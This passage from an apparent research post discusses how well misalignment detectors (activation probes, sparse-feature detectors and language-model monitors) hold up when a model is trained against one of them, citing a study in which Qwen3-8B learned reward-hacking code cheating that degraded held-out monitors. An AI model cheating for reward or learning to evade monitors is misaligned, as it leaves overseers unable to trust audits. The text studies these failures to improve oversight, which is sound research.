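A literature search found no experiment that puts a probe, a feature inventory and a circuit-level account under equal pressure. In the nearest comparison, Cundy and Gleave built a second lie detector from 1,598 sparse features whose descriptions mentioned lying or deceit. Its AUROC was 90%, compared with 99% for the probe on raw activations, and the probe also did better when both had only 300 labelled examples. These results measure accuracy before any pressure was applied, so they don't show which detector would have stayed accurate longer under pressure.

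A comment under *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a test that could fill the gap. Experimenters would take several methods of detecting misalignment and a benchmark for auditing them, then train against one of the methods. They would measure how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour.

The second measurement can be expressed in bits. Suppose a method that nobody trained against or used for selection starts with the error rates from MacDermott's scenario, so a clean result provides 3.2 bits of evidence. If 40% of misaligned models pass it after being trained against another method, a clean result provides only 1.2 bits, a loss of 2 bits.

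Aether Research ran something close to part of this test in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks where it could earn reward by cheating, and penalized it using one detector at a time. The detectors were two probes on a frozen copy of the model and four monitors built from a weaker and a stronger language model. Two of the monitors read only the final output, and the other two also read the reasoning.

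Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse at telling cheating from honest work, and may have affected them even more than it affected the other probe. Training against the weaker monitors also made the probes worse. Training against the stronger monitors rarely produced cheating that fooled them, and it tended to improve the other detectors.

In one training run against a weaker monitor, the AUROC of a stronger monitor not used in training fell from 99.6% to 81%, and both probes fell to chance, scoring honest and dishonest work as equally suspicious. An audit that relied on those probes would give no false reassurance, but it couldn't clear an honest model either. More often, cheating began to look less suspicious but remained distinguishable from honest work, so auditors could correct for this by choosing a new threshold.

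These results count against any simple budget in which an audit loses evidence only when someone selects on it, and against the assumption that a developer can train against one audit without changing another's error rates. The size of the effect is very uncertain because Aether used one model, one set of tasks and a few dozen runs. Some detectors also got slightly worse in control runs that had no penalty.

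A full comparison of the three kinds of audit would need four groups of models, one trained against each kind and one control, with all three audits applied to every model. The audits would also need similar false-pass rates at the start, since Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that differences in accuracy could otherwise hide the effect of the kind of audit. Twenty models per group would mean 80 training runs, and even if all 20 models in a group kept the fault, a false-pass rate near 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. The estimate would become less precise as training removed the fault from more models, because only models that keep the fault can produce false passes. If training removed it from 18 of the 20, only two would be left to estimate the rate.
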